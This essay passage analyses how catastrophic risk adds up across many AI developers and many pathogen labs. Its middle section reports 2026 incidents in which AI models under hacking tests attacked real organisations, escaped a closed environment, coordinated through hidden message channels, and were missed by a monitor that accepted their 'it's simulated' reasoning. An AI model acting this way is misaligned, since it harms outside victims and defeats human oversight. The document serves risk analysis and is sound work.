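Because p is so hard to measure for each company, another approach is to ask experts about the total risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

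The experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100% probability among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. If organisations and governments continued their existing practices, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design or self-replication. If governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, that probability fell to 12%, and the probability for misaligned AI fell from about 17% to 9%.

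"Catastrophic" here covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. This is much broader than an irreversible loss of control. A severe cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without humans losing control, and several of the risks involve deliberate misuse. Saeri and colleagues contrast their results with forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

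The numbers are probably too high even for the broader definition. The participants specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some participants volunteered for the survey, which may have attracted the most worried people. Participants also rated only the risks they work on, which may be the ones that worry them most. Nearly four in five came from Europe or North America.

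Saeri and colleagues explicitly warn against using the 18 risks to infer the chance of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask about the combined probability and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. At 10% each, the formula for aggregate risk would give a chance of 85%. But that treats the risks as independent, which is the same mistake as treating developers who share a method as independent.

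### Why an estimate for a few developers doesn't fit many

Neither scenario in the survey specifies how many developers there would be. An expert who answers 10% may be picturing the handful of companies now at the frontier, and the answer could be reasonable for that world and badly wrong for one with many more developers. Suppose the total risk is 10% and comes from six equal, independent developers. Each then has a risk of 1.7%. The last column of the table shows what happens to the total if the number of developers grows and each keeps that risk:

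| Number of developers | Risk from each, if the total is 10% | Total, if each has the same risk as one of the six |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7% | 10% |
| 12 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Almost 100% |

For the total risk to stay at 10% with a thousand developers, each would have to be about 165 times safer than one of the original six. The formula doesn't guarantee this, but it could happen if most newcomers had weak systems, or if society became much better at containing failures. If the six had shared causes of failure, their effective number would be lower, and a 10% total would mean each one's risk was more than 1.7%.

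Differences between developers make the extrapolation even harder. A total risk of about 10% could also come from five careful companies at 0.2% each and a careless one at 9%. Adding six newcomers as safe as the careful five would raise the total only to 11%. If one of the six were as careless as the 9% company, the total would rise to 19%.

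## What the incidents of 2026 show about shared causes

In the first seven months of 2026, AI models from four frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, broke into the computers of outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The companies have published enough detail to trace most of the causes.

In a test of this kind, a model attacks a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information. As in AISI's exercise, developers usually switch off the misuse filters, so safety depends on keeping the network closed to the outside world.

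### The incidents

OpenAI ran the test that led to the best-known incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents reached the internet from a closed test environment by exploiting flaws they found in a program that supplied it with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, because they expected to find material there that would help with their exercises. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward five days later.

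In the other incidents the network was already open, so the models did not have to break out. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv with about 35 employees, had built the simulated networks and mistakenly run them with a live internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's chief executive said in November that the isolation controls had not been set up and that the firm corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). He presumably meant the day in July when the firm learned of the problem, since the earliest known incident happened in January.

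| Developer | When it happened | Immediate cause | Who ran the test | How the developer found out | Time from finding out to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | Agents escaped through software flaws | OpenAI | Its own security alert on 19 July, which it linked to Hugging Face the next day | 1 day |
| OpenAI (a website) | Unknown | Network left open | Irregular | Irregular told it on 29 July | 6 days |
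| Anthropic (three incidents) | From April | Network left open | Irregular | Its own review, on 24 July | 6 days |
| Anthropic (a fourth) | January | Network left open | Irregular | Its own further checks, in August | Disclosed in September |
| Meta | Unknown | Network left open | Irregular | Irregular told it in late July | One to two weeks |
| Google (three companies) | May | Network left open | Irregular | Irregular told it in late July | About seven weeks |

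Two documents together show that all of Anthropic's incidents involved the same supplier, Irregular. The July post names Irregular as the partner in the first three, and Anthropic's later assessment attributes all four tests to one partner without naming it.

CTV News reported in early August that Meta had issued a statement blaming an error by Irregular. Google confirmed its case only on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. Google said it had not needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

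### One fault and four developers

Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that a spokesperson for Irregular described the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The firm later said the same about Google's case. The breaches as a whole had only two causes, Irregular's open network and the flaws in OpenAI's own test environment, although counting each breach separately makes the failure look widespread across the industry.

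These incidents can't tell us, even roughly, how much of each developer's risk has a shared cause, which is the unknown quantity in the earlier tables. The four failures at Irregular all came from one mistake, so they count as one observation of a shared cause, and the attack on Hugging Face is the only other observation. If we counted each developer's trouble with Irregular separately, four failures out of five would have a shared cause, and 20 developers would count as about five by the rule of thumb given earlier, but two observations are too few to support that estimate.

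The incidents are more useful as an illustration of how a shared supplier changes the risk. Suppose a supplier has a 10% chance each year of leaving its network open, and each client's model then has an 80% chance of breaking into something. Every developer has an 8% risk, whether it shares a supplier with others or not, but the totals for four developers are very different:

| | One supplier for all four | A separate supplier for each |
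|---|---|---|
| At least one developer has an incident | 10% | 28% |
| All four have one | 4.1% | 0.004% |

The shared supplier would cause as many years with an incident as the four separate suppliers only if it were almost three times as likely as each of them to make the mistake. But sharing a supplier makes a simultaneous failure of all four developers a thousand times more likely. Testing in-house is not clearly better, since OpenAI's own environment also failed, and more seriously.

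Developers also rely on outside testers to judge how dangerous a model is, and few organisations can do this at the highest level. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, relaying a CNBC report, quotes an AI engineer who lists only Irregular, the non-profit METR and Apollo Research as examples. METR also helped review the attack on Hugging Face and has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. There is no sign that any of these organisations has misjudged a model. If one did, all its clients would hold the same mistaken belief when deciding whether to deploy, as in the earlier example of a misleading safety test.

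### Why the models attacked

The models could reach real companies because the network was open, but this only partly explains why they attacked those companies. The incidents at different developers involved the same supplier, and they also had other similarities that help explain the attacks.

Several of the 2026 incidents began with an exercise that had no proper solution. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude could not reach its simulated target and looked for another on the internet. OpenAI traces its agents' behaviour back to 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open. The agent tried to break into the package software instead of giving up.

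OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each describe an exercise in which names also caused trouble, because the fictional target had the same name as a real company or website. The three models may have been working on the same exercise and attacked the same victim, but outsiders can't check because the companies have not identified the victims. Adding up the breaches in the table could therefore overstate the number of organisations affected.

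Anthropic first thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. It changed its mind after a longer investigation, and now thinks the models interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and pursued their task recklessly.

The evidence for this comes partly from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited what it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when it saw unambiguous proof. Copies of the model that saw the same pieces of output without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

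OpenAI's diagnosis is similar. It had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and it concluded that the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage. Training that rewards models for finishing tasks could plausibly have produced the same tendency at both companies. If so, no repair at Irregular could remove this common cause. This is a guess, because Anthropic searched its training for a single root cause and did not find one.

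Google argues the opposite, that its model's conduct was not misaligned because the model stopped on its own in all three cases. Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution. Its internal research model also stopped once it identified its target as real, and in July the company took this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. But when researchers reran the episode, the model continued the attack on most attempts. Google's three cases are better evidence than Anthropic's one, but a model that stopped only half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of stopping in all three. Google's model had also entered the companies' systems before it stopped.

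### How separate was the attack on Hugging Face?

The attack on Hugging Face looks like a different kind of failure. OpenAI's agents defeated controls that were in place, and many of them cooperated by leaving messages for each other. Anthropic found no coordination in its incidents, each of which involved a single copy of Claude.

The flaws behind this failure were in a commercial product made by JFrog, so any other developer that used it in the same way could have had the same weakness. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped check the repairs.

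The agents' failures were also connected over time. The research model was partly trained during weeks when agents could leave messages and get onto the internet. OpenAI closed the first message channel in early July, and agents using this model then invented another channel. On 19 July, a different model in a separate test found material the earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of the package software. Treating these runs as independent trials would be as misleading as it was for AISI's exercise.

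### Why the incidents don't give a rate

Of the four, only Anthropic has published a large count of the runs it examined. Its first review found six runs with a breach among 141,006, or one in about 23,500. After finding the fourth incident, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases it considered serious. That brought the total to seven in 481 million, or one in about 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 between the two reviews, even though the models' behavior had not changed.

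Neither number is the chance that a model attacks when it has the opportunity. Calculating that chance would require the number of runs in which the network was open by mistake, which Anthropic has not given. The chance could be high. When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs.

Incident counts are no guide to developers' relative safety either. Anthropic has disclosed the most incidents with Irregular, but it also searched hardest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could carry out a search on that scale. A small company with the same fault might never discover it.

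The number of affected developers is uncertain too. Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients had been affected. Its postmortem of 14 August gave no total, an omission that Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) criticizes. The list also includes only large developers that could afford outside tests, so it is weak evidence of how a field with hundreds of small developers would fail.

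### Who noticed?

Other people can contain a failure only if they notice it, and in these incidents they sometimes didn't. Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without knowing where it came from. When Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, the registry's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

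A developer's own monitoring can share the weakness of the model it watches. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour. This monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

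### Did the developers learn from each other?

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July of a failure led by chance to the discovery of an unrelated fault that affected four developers. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own transcripts on 23 July and to stop all its hacking tests the same day. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website, and it informed the other affected developers at about the same time.

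Anthropic and OpenAI both used Irregular, which exposed them to the same fault. But it also meant that Anthropic's discovery directly revealed a specific incident that OpenAI had not known about, and that one repair protected every client. With separate suppliers, OpenAI would have learned only that such a mistake was possible.

The failures were more spread out in time than their announcements, which clustered in July and August. The failures with known dates happened between January and July. They came to light together because one search led to the next.

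Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer acting on somebody else's failure before it knew of its own. It later built tests based partly on the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the other reported changes followed a developer's own incident:

- OpenAI stopped the test involved on 20 July, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. After the incidents at Irregular and AISI, it promised to review how it works with outside testers, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August.
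- Anthropic halted some training temporarily, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards.
- Google told the three companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests, as TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports.
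- Irregular paused the tests that had gone wrong and began a paper on how to run such tests safely.

OpenAI had been much slower to learn from its own warnings. Around 26 May, a team there saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff on duty traced a security tool's alert to the agents' activity but advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, after the package software had failed, investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. The leaders responsible for incidents had not understood what the messages meant.

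This history rests mainly on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine the incident independently, but only the events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), and most of the missed warnings came earlier.

News of an incident didn't always change what others were doing. AISI began its open-internet exercise four days after OpenAI's disclosure and revised its procedures only after its own agents had misbehaved.

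The changes since then have made Anthropic's models safer but have not removed the problem. In the recreated exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. At those rates, the chance of at least one harmful action in five independent runs would fall only from almost 100% to 83%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might take fewer harmful actions in a real one. Anthropic has resumed tests in which its models attack live targets, according to The Next Web.

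Developers that don't use Irregular depend on public disclosure. If OpenAI had kept quiet in July, Anthropic might not have searched its transcripts when it did, and Irregular's network could have stayed open longer. Google had known about its own case since late July, but other companies had to learn about it from a newspaper in September.

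## Pathogen laboratories as a real case of the same calculation

Laboratories that work with dangerous viruses already pose the kind of risk that people fear from AI developers, because there are many such laboratories and an accident at one could harm the whole world. Analysts have applied the formula for aggregate risk to these laboratories, using laboratory counts and infection records, but published estimates of the risk per laboratory differ by a factor of about 40 million.

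### From one laboratory to many

In 2012 the biochemist Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester, of Arizona State University's journalism school, estimated the risk from laboratories that study potential pandemic pathogens. Such pathogens are very deadly, spread easily or might come to do so, and are not already circulating among people. Klotz and Sylvester's HuffPost article, *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, gives an 80% chance that a pathogen escapes from at least one of 42 such laboratories within 12.8 years.

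The calculation uses a risk of about 0.3% a year for each laboratory. Forty-two laboratories working for 12.8 years make 538 laboratory-years, and 1 − 0.997^538 is 80%. The same inputs give 50% after five and a half years, which matches another of Klotz's 2012 results, reported in Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*. The arithmetic is therefore right, but 80% is the chance of at least one escape, and most escapes would not start a pandemic.

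The 12.8 years are now over, but nobody can say whether the forecast came true, because an infection that no one noticed would count as an escape and people still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. If each laboratory's risk is 0.3%, there was a 20% chance of no escapes, and if the risk is practically zero, that chance was close to 100%. Even proof that nothing had escaped would therefore favour the lower risk by only five to one. Klotz now calls the 2012 results out of date, according to Undark.

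*The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) uses better data from a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Between 2004 and 2010, workers in American laboratories at BSL-3, the second-highest of four safety levels, caught four infections from the pathogens they handled. The CDC recorded these infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, so the risk was about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one escape.

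The 0.2% figure is uncertain. The 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, because the CDC did not publish separate numbers, so the true rate for BSL-3 must be higher. With only four infections, statistical uncertainty alone also gives a range from about 0.05% to 0.5%. Klotz and Sylvester also counted an infected worker who went home as an escape, but *Dude, Where's My SARS?* in The Scientist reports that none of the infections in the CDC's data spread to anyone else.

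For their worst case, Klotz and Sylvester took a yearly escape risk of 2.4% per laboratory from an official assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. Ten laboratories would then have a 91% chance of at least one escape in ten years. They multiplied this by a 30% chance that an escape causes a pandemic and got 27%. But ten laboratories would have 2.4 escapes on average in that time, and each could start a pandemic. Allowing for that raises their worst case to 51%. With their most favourable assumptions, a 0.2% yearly risk of escape and a 1% chance that an escape causes a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic in ten years is 0.2%.

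The Kansas laboratory also shows how much an official risk estimate can change. The Department of Homeland Security first estimated the chance of an escape over the laboratory's 50-year life at more than 70%, then lowered it to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee rejected the new figure. It found, among other faults, that the department had not supported its estimates of human error and had handled dependencies between failures poorly.

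### Forty million to one

The sharpest dispute was over experiments that made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) multiplied the same 0.2% by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker sets off global spread. That gives each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic in a year.

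They put the death toll of such a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion, which doesn't follow from their inputs. A virus that infects 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kills 1% to 60% of those infected would kill between 17 million and 1.6 billion. The 2 million is probably a mistake for 20 million, because 20 million fits their estimate of at least 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

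Ron Fouchier, whose group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam did one set of the ferret experiments, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that the historical average ignored his laboratory's precautions. His staff handle the virus through gloves fitted to airtight boxes, work in pairs when handling animals, and are vaccinated against H5N1. After any possible exposure, they take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. The CDC inspects the laboratory every three years, and the Dutch government inspects it too. He concluded that an infection should spread beyond the laboratory "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years".

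This table breaks down the difference between the two estimates. The factors multiply to about 40 million.

| Fouchier's step | Lowers the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections, per person instead of per laboratory | 14 |
| Airtight boxes, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 |
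| Quarantine | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than a pandemic strain | 2 |

The first four steps concern the chance of an infection and together account for a factor of 2,000. The last three concern the chance that an infection spreads and account for a factor of 20,000. In the terms used for AI developers, the two sides disagreed more about containment than about the original accident.

### The base rate

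All 11 infections in the CDC's data, including the four in BSL-3 laboratories, were bacterial or fungal. Fouchier therefore treated the rate for viruses as less than one infection in the whole period. In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that he had removed the bacterial infections but kept the bacteriology laboratories in the total number of laboratory-years. They added that observing no events in n laboratory-years doesn't show that the rate is below 1/n. The usual 95% upper confidence limit is 3/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years this is 0.15%, only slightly lower than the 0.2% that Fouchier was trying to replace.

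Counting by person also made the risk look smaller, because the CDC's figures cover everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, including people who rarely did. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred records from a US government institute that logged hours of work. The institute recorded three infections in 634,500 hours, or about a 1% risk of infection for each person working full time for a year. That is roughly 165 times the rate per person in the CDC's BSL-3 data.

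### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the effects of the safeguards is valid only if each one works equally well whether or not the others do. Several of Fouchier's safeguards depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Klotz and Sylvester cite a simulation by Merler and colleagues in which an escape had a 5% to 15% chance of going undetected. If 5% of infections go unnoticed, and vaccination alone does little to stop an infected worker shedding virus, then quarantine and reduced shedding together can lower the risk of spread by a factor of about 20 at most. In Fouchier's calculation, they lower it by a factor of 10,000.

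Other accidents bypass all the safeguards at once. In three incidents at the CDC, staff took dangerous material out of a BSL-3 laboratory because they believed it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. Airtight boxes in that laboratory don't protect workers in the one that receives the material. Fouchier replied that these incidents had caused no infections, which is a fair point about how often such mistakes lead to harm, but his calculation still leaves out this way for a pathogen to escape.

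Shared causes of failure lower the total risk among developers if any one of them can cause a catastrophe. But they raise the risk with safeguards, because harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. A developer that reaches a tiny p by multiplying the effects of its own safety measures may therefore be underestimating its risk.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also found double counting. The 0.2% already partly reflects the protection from vaccines and prompt treatment, since many workers in the historical record had one or the other. They also thought vaccines and antivirals would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times.

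Fouchier conceded some of this in his *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015). He acknowledged that the factor of ten for his laboratory's equipment and training was an explicit assumption that needed more analysis, and that some bird flu viruses had no readily available vaccine. He did not withdraw the two factors of 100, which affect his estimate much more.

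Fouchier's critics make the stronger argument about multiplication, but their own estimate doesn't measure the risk at his laboratory. A well-run laboratory with airtight boxes is surely safer than the average, though nobody knows by how much. The National Research Council criticized the low estimate for the Kansas laboratory because it relied on optimism about human error, and the same criticism applies to Fouchier's figure.

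Separate infections are not always independent either. Walgate's *SARS escaped Beijing lab twice* reports that two researchers at one Beijing laboratory caught SARS in 2004, apparently in separate incidents. The resulting outbreak had eight confirmed or suspected cases at the time of the article, and hundreds of people were in quarantine. If infections were independent and every laboratory had a 0.2% risk a year, the chance of two infections at a given laboratory within a year would be about two in a million. Probably either the Beijing laboratory was far more dangerous than average, or one bad practice caused both infections.

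### Does the number of laboratories matter?

In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, Klotz (2015) argued that the risk from one laboratory was the wrong measure. He guessed that 30 laboratories would do this research for ten years. Fouchier answered that just over a handful of laboratories had worked on airborne spread of bird flu, all with rigorous precautions. The table gives the chance of at least one escaped infection in ten years, taking "just over a handful" to mean six.

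| Yearly risk per laboratory | 1 laboratory | 6 laboratories | 30 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (CDC data) | 2% | 11% | 45% |
| 0.02% (Klotz's guess for a very careful laboratory) | 0.2% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.0001% (Fouchier) | 0.001% | 0.006% | 0.03% |

The dispute over the risk per laboratory changes the result by a factor of up to 2,000, compared with at most five for the dispute over the number of laboratories.

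Klotz also argued that even Fouchier's infection rate was unacceptably high. With 30 laboratories, a 10% chance that an infection becomes a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it does, the expected toll is 14 deaths per laboratory per year. But the 10% comes from Fouchier's opponents. Fouchier's own estimate of the chance of spread is about one in 100,000, which gives an expected toll of roughly one death per laboratory every 700 years. Klotz's argument holds only if one accepts Fouchier's first four steps and rejects the other three.

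### Later estimates

The US government paid Gryphon Scientific for a much more detailed, 1,021-page analysis. According to Undark, Gryphon estimated that American influenza and coronavirus laboratories would together have one accidental infection every three to 8.5 years, and that each infection would have about a one in 250 chance of leading to a global pandemic. That works out to one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years. Gryphon's chance of spread is at most one-twelfth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's and more than 100 times Fouchier's.

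*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites Gryphon's estimate that research that deliberately creates potential pandemic pathogens carries a risk of 0.002% to 0.1% a year in the United States. It assumes that a quarter of the world's research of this kind happens there, which makes the worldwide risk 0.008% to 0.4% a year, excluding deliberate misuse. This calculation assumes that foreign laboratories are just as safe as American ones, although Lipsitch and Inglesby had warned that some countries have weaker standards.

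Gryphon's own analysts doubted that anyone could estimate the absolute risk, because the United States had no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents and near misses. They were more confident in comparisons, such as which experiments are riskier than others. Klotz thinks the data are good enough to estimate the absolute risk. In a later analysis, he estimated a 2.37% chance that laboratories like Fouchier's would start a pandemic within five years.

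He based his later work on reports that the National Institutes of Health released under a freedom of information request. They describe nearly 200 incidents, including needle pricks, dropped plates of infected cells and a mouse carrying an altered SARS virus that ran under a freezer. Most caused no infection, but several workers tested positive for diseases such as tuberculosis after leaving the laboratory. Undark also reports at least five escapes of SARS viruses in 20 years. These incidents and escapes make Fouchier's estimate implausible for laboratories in general, though they don't rule it out for one unusually careful laboratory.

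### When one actor decided for everyone

Laboratory accidents are unintentional, whereas the unilateralist's curse involves somebody choosing to act. A few historical cases involve such a choice.

The clearest example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859. He reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues note that many other people could have introduced rabbits, but it isn't clear that those people had considered the idea and rejected it. If most had never thought of it, Austin was not the most optimistic of many people who had weighed it, and the case is closer to ordinary carelessness than to the unilateralist's curse.

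The hydrogen bomb fits the model better. By the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four had decided to keep it secret. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the design together and published it. They accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb, but they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm by shielding policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be too soon to say whether publishing was wrong. Anyone counting the actors beforehand would probably have counted only the four governments.

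More than one group attempted the H5N1 experiments. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin-Madison obtained results similar to Fouchier's, and others seem to have tried and failed, according to *Dangerous for ferrets* (Doherty and Thomas, 2012). If Fouchier had not made such a virus, somebody else would have.

According to *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates*, an American advisory board asked both groups to halt publication while it examined whether the details could help someone make a weapon. Both papers came out in 2012. In January of that year, the lead researchers and 37 colleagues had agreed to stop the experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, when leading researchers said that the conditions for resuming had been met in some countries and nearly met in others, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies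 for Research Using Pathogens*. The pause shows that a small field can stop together, though the decision to resume was left to the people who wanted to do the work.

Whether the experiments did more good than harm is still unknown. Fouchier wrote in 2015 that a decade of such studies had produced no recorded infections. CDC scientists said the results had helped them judge which viruses in nature were most threatening, but Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no evidence that this had improved any decision.

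The synthesis and publication of horsepox, the smallpox relative in Lewis and colleagues' example, is just as hard to score. Nobody is known to have used the publication to make smallpox, but the information can't be withdrawn.

Only one of these four decisions clearly turned out badly. We can't use them to estimate how often acting alone does harm, because historians choose cases in which somebody acted. When everyone refrains, there is usually nothing to write about. The four governments' silence about the hydrogen bomb is well known mainly because a magazine broke it.

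### What carries over to AI developers

An error in the estimated risk per actor carries over directly to the total risk. For ten laboratories over ten years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range gives a 1% to 9.5% chance of a pandemic, while Fouchier's estimate gives at most three in a billion. Knowing the exact number of laboratories would not narrow that gap. Likewise, an exact count of AI developers would not settle the total risk of a catastrophe while the risk per developer is unknown.

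Even someone who is 99% sure that Fouchier is right, and otherwise believes the 0.1% figure, should put the ten-year risk at about 0.1%, roughly 300,000 times higher than three in a billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby, citing Toby Ord and colleagues, made a similar point that when a calculation gives an extremely small probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than its result. A developer that claims a one-in-a-billion risk is in effect claiming to be almost certain that its own reasoning is correct.

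Anyone can abuse this argument to make a risk look large by giving a little weight to an alarming guess. In the laboratory dispute, the higher estimate deserves weight because it starts from actual infections. Estimates for AI, high or low, have no comparable starting point. Developers have recorded incidents, such as the break-ins of 2026, but no general AI has yet caused a catastrophe, and nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe.

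Virologists also know what they are trying to contain. Past influenza pandemics show how far the virus spreads, and a laboratory can test its strain against drugs before an accident. Natural pandemics, which occur about once every 30 years, also provide a baseline for judging the risk from laboratories, whereas AI has no natural rate of catastrophe to compare with the risk from developers. Fouchier said the next pandemic was orders of magnitude more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate, ten laboratories would create a yearly risk of about 1%, compared with roughly 3% from nature.

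The CDC's inspectors can check a laboratory's airflow, training and vaccination records against standards based on decades of accidents. An inspector at an AI company can check its security and test results, but has no record yet of how often systems that passed such tests later escaped control.
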